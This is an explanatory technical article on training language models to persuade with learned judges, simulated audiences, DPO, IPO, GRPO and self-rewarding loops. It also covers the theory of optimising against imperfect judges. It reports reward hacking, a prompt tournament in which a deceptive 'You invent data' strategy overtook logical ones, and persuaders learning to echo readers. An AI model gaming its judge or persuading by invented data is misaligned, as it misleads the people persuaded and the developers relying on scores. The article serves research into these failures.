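# Training language models to persuade by self-play and a learned judge of persuasiveness

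## What the training loop consists of and what would count as success

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write arguments, advertisements and political messages, and developers can train them to write more persuasively. In one kind of training loop, the model writes several drafts, a second program scores each for persuasiveness, and a training procedure makes the model more likely to write text like the drafts that scored best. In a variant called self-play, the model also competes with a copy of itself or with another model that learns at the same time.

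Suppose a town council wants households to put food scraps in a separate bin. It has a model write ten versions of a leaflet, and a second model scores each one out of ten for how well it would persuade a doubtful resident. The first model is adjusted after each batch, and after thousands of batches its first attempt at a leaflet scores nine. No resident has read a leaflet yet, so the council still doesn't know whether the leaflets will get anyone to sort their scraps.

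### The parts of the loop

The loop has four parts. The persuader is the model that writes the leaflet. The judge is a model that scores the leaflet, and its score is a proxy for persuasiveness, meaning a measurable substitute for what the council wants. The update rule turns scores into changes in the persuader, usually by altering its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The audience is the people the text should persuade, or a model playing one of them. Competitive versions add an opponent, such as a model that writes leaflets against the scheme.

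A judge can be a reward model, which developers train on data about persuasion to score new text. The data can be comparisons or recorded changes of opinion. Moorjani, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Audience-Centric Natural Language Generation via Style Infusion*, used about 16,000 pairs of arguments in which human annotators had picked the more persuasive one. Their judge matched the annotators' choice 89 per cent of the time, and 87 per cent on two topics held out of its training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used changes of opinion. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's view.

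A prompted judge needs no such data. It is a general language model given an instruction like "rate this leaflet from 1 to 10". That makes it cheap, but evidence on its accuracy conflicts. *Must Read*, a survey of the field by Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), cites one study in which such judges did about as well as people and another in which they ranked arguments with only about 55 per cent accuracy.

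With a simulated audience, a language model plays the resident, answers the persuader and states how far it agrees. The change in that stated agreement can then serve as the score, so that one model is both audience and judge. *ToMAP* (2025) uses this design. For each argument it takes the listener's agreement with the target claim after the listener has replied, and subtracts the agreement from before:

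reward ∝ S(after) − S(before)

A listener that moves from 0.4 to 0.5 gives a difference of 0.1. The method rescales this difference to between −1 and 1, giving more credit for gains on claims the listener already largely accepts, since further movement is harder there. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) builds the listener more explicitly, with a simulator that splits each message into separate points, updates the probabilities in a network of beliefs, and puts the new state into words as the listener's reply.

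A model's judgment of how persuasive a reply is depends on whether it plays the listener or an observer. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) had eight models judge replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark called a delta to replies that change it. Each model judged each reply twice, once as the person who posted and once as an observer predicting that person's reaction. All eight were harder to persuade as observers.

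### Four kinds of loop

The simplest version is a single round of selection, or best-of-n, in which the persuader writes n drafts and the council prints the one with the highest score. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in live conversations, where their reward model chose each reply from 12 candidates in one experiment and 20 in another. Selection doesn't change the persuader, so its next batch of drafts will be no better than the last, and it has to generate all n drafts every time.

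When the judge is frozen, only the persuader changes over repeated rounds. Each batch of scores changes the persuader's weights, and the updated model writes the next batch of leaflets. The judge's scores can reflect only what its training data or general knowledge contained about residents before the loop began. Meanwhile, the persuader may drift towards kinds of leaflet unlike any in the judge's training data, where the scores are least trustworthy.

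Developers can also retrain the judge between rounds. This adds new information about people if the council shows residents the latest leaflets and trains the judge on their reactions, but not if it trains the judge on text that the judge itself has labelled. Moorjani and colleagues considered something close to the second approach. They had enlarged their data with sentences from news articles that their judge scored above existing arguments, and could have trained the judge on these as the persuader learned. They decided against it because they expected the weak labels to dilute what the judge had learned from people.

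In self-play, the persuader faces a copy of itself, an earlier version, or a partner that learns alongside it. The partner might be a rival that argues for keeping a single bin, or a simulated resident that gets better at resisting. An opponent that also improves keeps exposing the persuader's weaknesses after a fixed one would have become easy to beat. Programs mastered chess and Go by playing themselves, but the rules of those games determine who has won. A dispute about food scraps has no such rules, so a self-play loop for persuasion still needs a judge or a listener's stated opinion to decide the winner, and that verdict may be as faulty as in any other loop.

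The term "self-improvement" doesn't suit selection, because nothing improves. It only loosely fits repeated rounds with a frozen judge, where the persuader learns from its own drafts but towards a standard that outsiders set in advance. A loop whose judge keeps learning from residents does improve, but the residents supply what it learns. Self-play fits the term best because the system produces its own increasingly difficult exercises, although what improves is its performance under the judge's scoring.

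### How researchers measure persuasion in people

The standard measure is attitude change. The council would ask residents how far they agree, from 0 to 100, with statements such as "Every household should sort its food waste". It would then give the leaflet to a random half of them and a leaflet about parking to the other half, the control group, and ask everyone again. If the first group ends at an average of 61 and the control group at 55, the leaflet had an effect of 6 points. The control group is necessary because answers also change for other reasons, such as a news story or being asked twice.

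Those points measure an average shift along a scale, so a 6-point shift does not mean that 6 per cent of readers changed sides. The two kinds of figure can look very different. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), ordinary people recruited online moved participants 4.7 points relative to the control group, and AI systems beat them by 8.2 points, so the AI effect was around 13 points. Yet 48 per cent of the participants who began opposed to the position supported it after talking to an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, which removes any effect of simply having had a conversation.

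The timing of the measurement also matters. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes noted that opinions collected straight after a conversation are easy to gather but capture only short-term effects, and that people may not hold the opinions they report. Follow-up surveys help with the first problem. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues asked three opinion questions before and after each conversation and recontacted some participants a month later. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

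Perceived persuasiveness, which is how convincing readers say they find a text, is a different measure and much easier to collect. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people discussed a topic with GPT-5 and rated it as more persuasive when it shared their opinion. A judge trained on such ratings could therefore reward leaflets for matching the views of residents who already recycle.

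Researchers disagree about how much the ratings reveal about real effects. A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude across 40 cases. Critics reply that a correlation among readers need not hold among messages, as an invented example shows. Three residents rate leaflet A at 8, 6 and 4, and it moves them by 6, 4 and 2 points. Three others rate leaflet B at 7, 5 and 3, and it moves them by 7, 5 and 3 points. Ratings and movement correlate at 0.83 over all six residents, but leaflet A has the higher average rating and the smaller average effect. A judge that went by ratings would therefore choose the less persuasive leaflet.

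The critics' point shows only that such reversals can happen. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes the dispute and cites randomised evidence against the critics, in which vaping-prevention advertisements that viewers found more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. Ratings may work for some kinds of message and fail for others, which is a reason to check them in each new setting.

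### Three levels of success

A training loop can succeed in three senses. The persuader can score higher with the judge used in training. It can do better with simulated audiences, played by models not used in training. Or it can change people's attitudes or actions.

The loop directly optimizes the training score, so the score is very likely to rise. Part of the rise may come from reward hacking, in which the persuader exploits the judge's errors. For example, if the judge overrates leaflets that contain statistics, the persuader will fill its leaflets with statistics, whether or not they are sound.

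Testing a persuader on held-out audiences reveals errors specific to one judge. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small Llama model against a single simulated listener, also a Llama model, and found that the persuader improved against listeners from the Mistral and Qwen families too. This suggests that it had not merely learned the quirks of one listener.

Testing on held-out models does not rule out quirks that language models share. When Chen and colleagues compared their eight models with the forum's deltas on 3,016 matched pairs of replies, they found only slight agreement, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.079 and 0.178 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the disagreement may be noise, since each delta records one person's reaction, which another person might not have predicted well either. But the models agreed with one another considerably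 more than with people, which noise in the deltas cannot explain. The models also consistently favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas replies that brought in new material did better with human posters. A persuader could therefore learn to echo the reader's own words and win over three held-out models without persuading residents.

A training method can fail to have its intended effect in trials on people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on persuasive text changed attitudes 73 per cent more than a model trained only on conspiracy material. The trial supported none of its other hypotheses. Preference optimisation trains a model towards the preferred one of two responses, and one explanation the paper offers is that the preferred response is not necessarily the one that changes opinion more.

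A message's effect on attitudes can also differ from its effect on actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models urged people to sign real petitions, and in the larger of two experiments the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on attitudes and signing were only weakly correlated, at 0.05 across 15 conditions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the other. Supplying information about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes and the least effective for getting signatures. In a smaller experiment closer to the council's problem, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents received AI-written letters about the climate. Their empathic concern rose, but their behaviour did not change consistently.

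Older research suggests otherwise. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* drew on 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The petition result is weak evidence that attitudes and actions are unrelated in general, because it comes from only fifteen conditions and eight strategies, which are few for estimating a correlation. The strategies' effects on signing also ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which leaves little variation for attitudes to predict. The result is still good evidence that developers should measure actions directly if they want to influence them.

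### From debate archives to learned judges

Training a judge requires examples of persuasion succeeding and failing, and two collections from 2016 supplied many of them. One was the set of argument pairs that Moorjani and colleagues later used. The other came from ChangeMyView, where the deltas provide free labels. These labels are limited because, as Bozdag and colleagues point out, success on the forum also depends on the topic, the original poster's stubbornness and the community's customs. Researchers studying religious and political debates found that the audience's prior beliefs often predicted the outcome better than the language of the argument did.

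Researchers first used these data to predict which argument would win. Work on generating persuasive text followed in 2021 and 2022, when several groups used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach dialogue systems to ask for charitable donations. They rewarded the systems for persuasion and for qualities such as empathy and politeness, and penalised repetition.

The 2022 system of Moorjani and colleagues already had most of the modern loop. It trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, both to imitate the arguments that annotators had preferred and to score well with the frozen judge. With nine-tenths of the weight on the judge, the system produced poor arguments, but they showed some of the strongest shifts in features associated with winning, such as brevity. One argument read, in full, "Plastic water bottles are bad because they are not recyclable." The tests were automatic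 and covered features of style and overlap with reference texts. No readers reported whether the output had persuaded them.

*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) then assembled a larger dataset of 1.57 million pairs from social media, where the better text in a pair was the one that had drawn more engagement. By then general models were good enough to act as prompted judges and simulated listeners, which removed the need for labels. Hackenburg and colleagues returned to human data for their 2025 reward model, using measured shifts of opinion. Over the decade, a high score has meant at different times that annotators found a text convincing, that a forum user declared a change of mind, that followers clicked, or that survey answers changed.

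## How a judge's score is turned into more persuasive text

Suppose the council's persuader writes four leaflets and the judge scores them 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers can use these scores to pick a leaflet, or to change the persuader's instructions or weights. The methods below are ordered from those that leave the persuader unchanged to those that change it most.

### Selecting drafts and prompts

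Best-of-n keeps the leaflet that scored 0.9 and discards the rest. How much this helps depends on how often the persuader writes something good. If one draft in twenty would score 0.9 or more, the chance of getting at least one is 19 per cent with four drafts, 46 per cent with 12 and 64 per cent with 20. Each extra draft adds less than the one before, and selection cannot produce a leaflet that the persuader would never write.

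Developers can also search for better prompts, the instructions the model follows when it writes. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) did this with a tournament in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They began with 35 prompts in seven families, such as logic, authority and emotional appeal. The prompts included "You use statistics to win debates" and "You invent data". Two copies of a model, each with a different prompt, argued for opposite answers to a question about a story, and a judge model that had not read the story chose between them. Each pair of prompts was matched four times, so that the model using each prompt argued for both the right and the wrong answer and went both first and second.

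The researchers gave each prompt an Elo rating, a measure from chess in which the gap between two ratings determines the expected chance that prompt i beats prompt j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

In each generation the lower-rated half of each family was dropped, and a language model wrote new prompts inspired by the survivors. If the council's four leaflets came from four prompts in one family, the prompts behind the 0.6 and 0.9 leaflets would survive. After 20 generations the evolved prompts had an average rating of 544, compared with 412 for an equally large set that a model had written without any selection. That gap means winning about 68 per cent of debates, according to the formula. However, the ratings reflect success with only one judge model. In one run the deception family overtook the logical one in the last two generations, which suggests that lying worked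 on that judge.

### Training on the winning draft

Rejection fine-tuning changes the weights so that the persuader becomes more likely to write the 0.9 leaflet. If π(y) is the probability that the persuader writes text y when given the task, training minimises

loss = −log π(winning draft)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it, so this training raises those probabilities for the winning leaflet. Unlike best-of-n, it also affects future leaflets. But the training uses only the winning leaflet, so the update would be the same whether the three losing leaflets all scored 0.1 or all scored 0.8.

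El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used this method for sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two drafts, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. In new contests judged by simulated people, the trained models beat the untrained ones between 53 and 54 per cent of the time on average. The gains may be small because choosing the better of only two drafts is weak selection. A variation also trained the model to predict the simulated people's comments on the drafts, since comments can show which parts of a pitch worked. This variation did slightly better on average, though not for every model and task.

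In experiments with *ToMAP*, fine-tuning a small Qwen model on its own successful conversations raised the average shift in simulated listeners' agreement from 11.8 to 12.5 points, while reinforcement learning raised it to 14.6. For a small Llama model, fine-tuning raised the shift from 12.4 to 12.7 points and reinforcement learning raised it to 21.8. The comparison is a little unfair to fine-tuning, because its data included every conversation with a positive shift, however small. But reinforcement learning made the Qwen model less persuasive to Phi-4, a listener not used in training.

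### Training on a winner and a loser

Preference optimisation uses both the best and the worst draft, pairing the leaflet that scored 0.9 with the one that scored 0.2. Including the low-scoring draft can help a good deal. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024), a study of instruction-following models, found that training on pairs helped, whereas training on additional high-scoring answers did not.

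The best-known version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It has the same goal as reinforcement learning, which is to raise the average score without moving too far from the starting model:

maximise: average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, the KL divergence measures how far the trained persuader's output has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the model close to the kinds of text on which the judge is accurate, and it stops the model from writing a single high-scoring answer over and over. The ideal solution is

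π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(score(y)/β)

Suppose the four leaflets were the only ones possible and equally likely at the start. With β at 1, the probability of the leaflet scored 0.9 would rise from 25 to 34 per cent. With β at 0.1, it would rise to 94 per cent. A low β therefore makes the persuader almost always produce the leaflet the judge scores highest, even if the judge is wrong.

DPO aims for this solution without using a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives a text's score as β × log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], plus a term that is the same for every text on that task. DPO assumes that the chance of one text beating another depends only on the difference between their scores, so the shared term cancels. For a winner w and a loser l, the loss is

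loss_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

The logarithm containing w measures how much more likely the winner has become since training began, and the one containing l does the same for the loser. σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when that number is near 1. Before training, both logarithms are zero, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, if the 0.9 leaflet becomes twice as likely and the 0.2 leaflet half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63. Each update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and pushes harder on pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

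DPO uses only the order of the scores. Leaflets scored 0.9 and 0.2 produce the same update as leaflets scored 0.56 and 0.54, although residents might see no difference between the second pair.

The DPO loss also keeps falling, without limit, as the gap between winner and loser widens. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead sets a target for the gap and squares the distance from it:

loss_IPO = ( log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] − 1/(2τ) )²

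The constant τ plays the same role as β. With τ at 0.5 the target is 1, which the model reaches when the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is 2.7 times what it was at the start. If the gap grows further, the loss rises again. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that the squared form, unlike the DPO loss, keeps the model near its starting point. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) similarly explains that the score implied by DPO can grow until it outweighs the KL penalty and causes over-optimisation.

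In the one trial on people that isolated this step, IPO added little. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* built its pairs from existing data on how far arguments had changed readers' ratings. Both arguments in a pair supported the same claim, and the winner had moved opinion over two points further than the loser. After supervised fine-tuning on the same collection of arguments, IPO raised the average change in opinion only from 0.178 to 0.185, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was not a strong test of preference optimisation in general, because the model had already trained on the data used for the pairs and never wrote new drafts for comparison. The researchers also chose the settings by checking whether the output was coherent, not whether it was persuasive.

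### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the persuader writes new leaflets throughout training, and all of their scores are used to update it. Each update makes leaflets that scored higher than expected more likely and the others less likely. The difference between a leaflet's score and the expected score is called its advantage.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional model to estimate the expected score. It also limits each update, which is called clipping. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) compares the new probability of an output with the old one and removes any incentive to move their ratio outside a narrow band. If the band is 20 per cent either way, making a word in the 0.9 leaflet more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain in that update. The KL penalty instead limits how far the model moves over the whole of training.

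Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, does without the additional model. It has the persuader write a group of drafts for the same task and uses their average as the expected score. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) gives the formula:

advantage of a draft = (its score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The table applies it to the four leaflets and to two groups with less variation.

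| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −1.4, −0.2, +0.2, +1.4 |
| 0.54, 0.55, 0.55, 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.007 | −1.4, 0, 0, +1.4 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the original group, the best leaflet gets a large positive advantage, the worst gets an equally large negative one, and the middle two have little effect. When all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero, so the persuader learns nothing from the scores, whether the leaflets are all excellent or all useless. (Programs usually add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Ties don't help the other methods either. Best-of-n can only pick at random, and Yuan and colleagues discarded tied pairs.

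When scores are nearly equal, dividing by their standard deviation makes differences of 0.01 affect the persuader's training as strongly as differences of 0.7 would, so small random errors by the judge can steer it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to leave out the division. Doing so weakens the signal from tasks at which only a rare attempt succeeds.

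PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the score, while GRPO adds it to the loss. If the persuader has become twice as likely as the starting model to write the 0.9 leaflet, subtracting the penalty with β at 0.1 reduces that leaflet's score to 0.83. If it has become a hundred times as likely, the score falls to 0.44, which is lower than the 0.5 leaflet's score, assuming that leaflet's probability hasn't changed.

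Developers can also limit what reinforcement learning controls. *PersuaRL* (2026), a system for conversations about insurance, uses GRPO only to decide which of several expert modules should contribute to a reply. The model that writes the reply learns by imitating reference replies and never trains on the judge's score, so it can't easily learn wording that exploits the judge. The system still improved in human evaluations. However, this design probably limits how persuasive the system can become, since a model that imitates existing replies is unlikely to discover much more persuasive ones.

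### Scoring single texts and conversations

Each leaflet gets one score, and GRPO assigns the same advantage to every word in it. If the 0.9 leaflet contains an excellent argument and a paragraph of padding, the update makes both more likely. Over many leaflets, the boost to padding should average out, because padding also appears in drafts that score badly.

In a conversation, it is harder to tell which messages deserve credit. Suppose the persuader sends a resident ten messages, and the judge scores only whether the resident agrees at the end. The third message may have won the resident over and the seventh may nearly have lost them, but all ten get the same credit. Conversations also often have the same outcome. If four conversations with a stubborn resident all end in refusal, their forty messages give GRPO no training signal. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic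 Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained on groups of four conversations with rewards only at the end, and the share of groups with four identical outcomes grew as training went on.

A common remedy is to reward progress during the conversation. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose among 27 persuasive strategies in ten-turn conversations about donations. The system earned rewards when the listener agreed to donate and when the donation followed, and it lost some reward if the listener changed their mind. Without that penalty, the system could gain reward by winning agreement that the listener soon withdrew.

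*ToMAP* scores each message separately because training on whole conversations proved difficult. This favours messages with an immediate effect. Suppose the persuader asks what puts a resident off the food bin, and agreement stays at 0.2. The resident mentions the smell, the persuader explains how to prevent it, and agreement rises to 0.6. The question gets no credit, although the explanation depended on it. Liu and colleagues avoid this by tracking the simulated listener's beliefs after every turn and crediting each message with later changes in belief as well as the immediate one.

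### Repeating the loop with new drafts

All the methods that change the weights can run for many rounds, and new drafts make the later rounds more useful. Once the persuader no longer writes anything like the 0.2 leaflet, training against it further achieves little. The persuader now needs to learn the difference between a 0.8 leaflet and a 0.9 one. A fixed set of pairs also provides no check on new kinds of text. Calandriello and colleagues warn that training on such a set can produce a bad model with a low loss, because the model has come to write texts that the data do not cover.

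They also proved that training on new drafts can be a form of self-play. In their online version of IPO, the current model writes both drafts in each pair and a trained judge picks the winner. On average, the resulting updates are identical to those in a game where the model tries to write texts that the judge prefers to a copy's texts, with a KL penalty for straying from the starting model. The copy supplies rival texts but does not argue back. The updates stop at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing how it writes.

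If the judge is frozen, the drafts may eventually all score near the top, and further rounds will then teach the model little except how to exploit the judge's errors. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives these problems, limited feedback and reward hacking, as the motive for improving the judge as well. Retraining the judge on residents' reactions to the latest leaflets would help, but residents would have to take part in every round.

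### When the model is its own judge

A model that scores its own drafts removes the need for those residents. Yuan and colleagues built an early version with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of evaluating answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The updated model wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

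Two such rounds raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9 to 20.4 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model's agreement with human rankings of pairs also rose, from 78.7 to 81.7 per cent. But its answers more than doubled in length, and longer answers tend to get higher ratings, so length may explain part of the gain in win rate. The researchers' own blind comparisons also favoured the later versions. They expected the improvement to level off in practice.

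The judge soon stopped improving in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which reports four rounds. An ordinary self-rewarding judge's agreement with people was 63.0 per cent after the first round, 64.1 after the second and 61.5 after the fourth. The paper's new method also has the model compare its own judgments and train on the better ones. This helped, but agreement still peaked in the second round, rising from 57.7 to 66.6 per cent before falling to 63.0.

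*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of the early gains. The probability that a single round fails is at least on the order of √(κ/n), where n is the number of training samples and κ is larger for a worse starting model. With repeated rounds, the influence of a bad start shrinks exponentially and the model settles into a stable state. But in the early rounds the model is rewarding answers it was already confident about, and is not yet learning any outside standard. A stable persuader could still write leaflets that residents ignore, so stability alone would not help the council.

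Whether a loop improves or collapses depends heavily on how good the judge is at the start. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained several models on safety questions and used GPT-5 as the standard for both answers and judgments. The share of good answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 86.6 per cent to 88.8, 89.8 and 90.1 over three rounds, with most of the gain in the first. The share from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 88.6 to 45.4 per cent, although nobody had tampered with its training.

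The researchers then changed some of the judgments made by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When at least 85 per cent of the initial judgments matched GPT-5's, the answers improved over three rounds. At 81 per cent agreement the answers hardly changed, and at 72 per cent they got 13 points worse. At 17 per cent, the share of good answers fell from 90 to 12 per cent.

At the 72 per cent level, nearly all of the damage after the first update came from the judge changing along with the model. After an identical first update, the self-judging model lost another 12.8 points, while the model with a frozen judge lost 0.1. The self-judging model uses the same weights to write answers and judge them, so training on bad judgments can make its next judgments worse. Zhu and colleagues reduced this effect by weakening the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts. The small Llama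 model then finished at 84.4 per cent instead of 45.4, still below its starting level.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) identifies the judge as the bottleneck across such systems. Attempts to refine answers stall when the judge's scores keep rising but accuracy does not, and training fails when the model's own bad examples enter the data.

None of these self-judging experiments trained a model to persuade, and persuasiveness is probably harder to judge than safety. Bozdag and colleagues cite a study in which prompted judges were 55 per cent accurate, far below the 85 per cent agreement at which the Llama model improved. The comparison is rough, because the two percentages measure different things and how accurate a judge must be varies with the model and the task. Even so, it gives little reason to expect a persuader to keep improving by its own judgment unless people's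 reactions regularly corrected that judgment.

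## Theory: what optimising against an imperfect judge should produce

Simple mathematical models predict that the size of an imperfect judge's errors limits how much it can help a persuader, and that the pattern of those errors determines whether further optimisation makes the text less persuasive.

### Selection with Gaussian errors

Suppose that a leaflet's score is its true persuasiveness plus an error:

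score = T + E

T is the attitude change the leaflet would cause in residents, and E is unrelated to T. Suppose also that both follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. With best-of-n, the expected gain over an average draft is

gain = ρ × σ × m(n)

Here ρ is the correlation between scores and true persuasiveness, σ is the standard deviation of true persuasiveness among the drafts, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winning score is on average m(n) standard deviations above the mean. But a draft whose score is one standard deviation above the mean is, on average, only ρ standard deviations above the mean in true persuasiveness.

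A table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives m(n) as 1.63 for 12 drafts, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With a correlation of 0.3, the gains are 0.49, 0.56 and 0.75 standard deviations. If the leaflets' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points on the council's 100-point scale, these gains are about 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 points. Going from 12 drafts to 100 adds only half a point. Returns diminish because m(n) can't exceed √(2 log n), which grows very slowly.

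Improving the judge helps much more than adding drafts. Raising the judge's correlation with actual persuasiveness from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the gain for any number of drafts. With the original judge, it would take about a thousand drafts to match the gain from 12 drafts with the better one. Variety among the drafts matters as much as the judge's accuracy. If the persuader writes nearly identical leaflets, the spread in their persuasiveness, σ, is close to zero, and even a perfect judge would produce almost no gain.

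Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.3 means the judge picks the better of two random drafts 60 per cent of the time. The 55 per cent accuracy that Bozdag and colleagues cite for prompted judges would correspond to a correlation of 0.16, and the gain from 12 drafts would fall to about 0.25 standard deviations.

The model also applies to preference optimisation, which pairs the highest-scoring draft with the lowest-scoring one. According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), the highest and lowest of 12 Gaussian draws are on average 3.26 standard deviations apart. With a correlation of 0.3, the higher-scoring leaflet in such a pair would be the more persuasive one about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for random pairs. Nearly a quarter of the training pairs would still label the less persuasive leaflet as the winner.

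Selection also makes the scores misleading. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The draft with the highest score is likely to be one that the judge overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the effect. Each extra point of score brings, on average, this many points of real improvement:

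Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

This fraction equals ρ², so with a correlation of 0.3 it is 0.09, and the score rises by about eleven points for every point of real improvement. But as long as the errors are Gaussian and unrelated to true persuasiveness, more selection always brings some real improvement.

### Errors that make more selection harmful

Some departures from this model are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if the judge scores every leaflet two points too high, the ranking doesn't change, so the same leaflet is chosen. Errors do harm only if they favour worse drafts as selection gets stronger.

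One way this can happen is that the judge is less consistent about bad drafts than about good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed questions with right and wrong answers, but their reasoning carries over to leaflets that work and leaflets that don't. Suppose that the scores of effective leaflets average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Ineffective ones average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, because some contain gimmicks that the judge loves. Among a few drafts, the top scorer will usually be an effective leaflet, since those score higher on average. Among very many drafts, the top scorer will be an extreme case, and the more variable group produces more of those. The highest score among ineffective leaflets catches up at roughly

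n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

which is 90 drafts in this example. If the ineffective leaflets' standard deviation were 2 instead of 1.5, it would be just 3. The formula is only a rough guide to when to stop. To apply it without labelled answers, Yano and colleagues split the scores into two clusters and assume that the higher cluster contains the right answers. The council could not check the equivalent assumption about leaflets without asking residents.

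Optimising against an imperfect judge can fail even when the judge is unbiased. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the judge's errors average zero at every level of quality. The judge scores very good and very bad drafts exactly, but its scores for middling drafts are very noisy. With enough selection, the winner is always a middling draft whose score was raised by noise.

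Rare but very large errors by the judge can also remove nearly all the gain from selection. Suppose a judge ranks leaflets perfectly, except that one leaflet in a thousand triggers a glitch and scores higher than any normal leaflet can. The expected gain from picking the top-scoring draft is 1.61 standard deviations with 12 drafts and 2.27 with 100. With 1,000 drafts it falls to 1.19, because the winner is more likely than not to have triggered the glitch, and with 5,000 it is almost zero.

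Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the value grows. Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty does not reliably prevent harm from such errors. Suppose a persuader writes its usual leaflets, except that one in a thousand is worthless but scores 10,000. Its average score rises by about 10. If the starting model wrote such a leaflet once in a million times, the KL divergence is only 0.006, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.0006 points. The council would see a huge improvement in the average score, while residents would receive practically the same leaflets as before. Capping the score, for example at ten, rules out this failure but would not prevent the glitch in the previous example.

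Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. They also examined two general-purpose reward models and found scores that looked close to Gaussian. When they searched for extreme scores, they found only small increases, on text that the starting model would almost never write. This is only modest evidence that heavy tails are not the usual problem, because the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts and neither model was a judge of persuasion.

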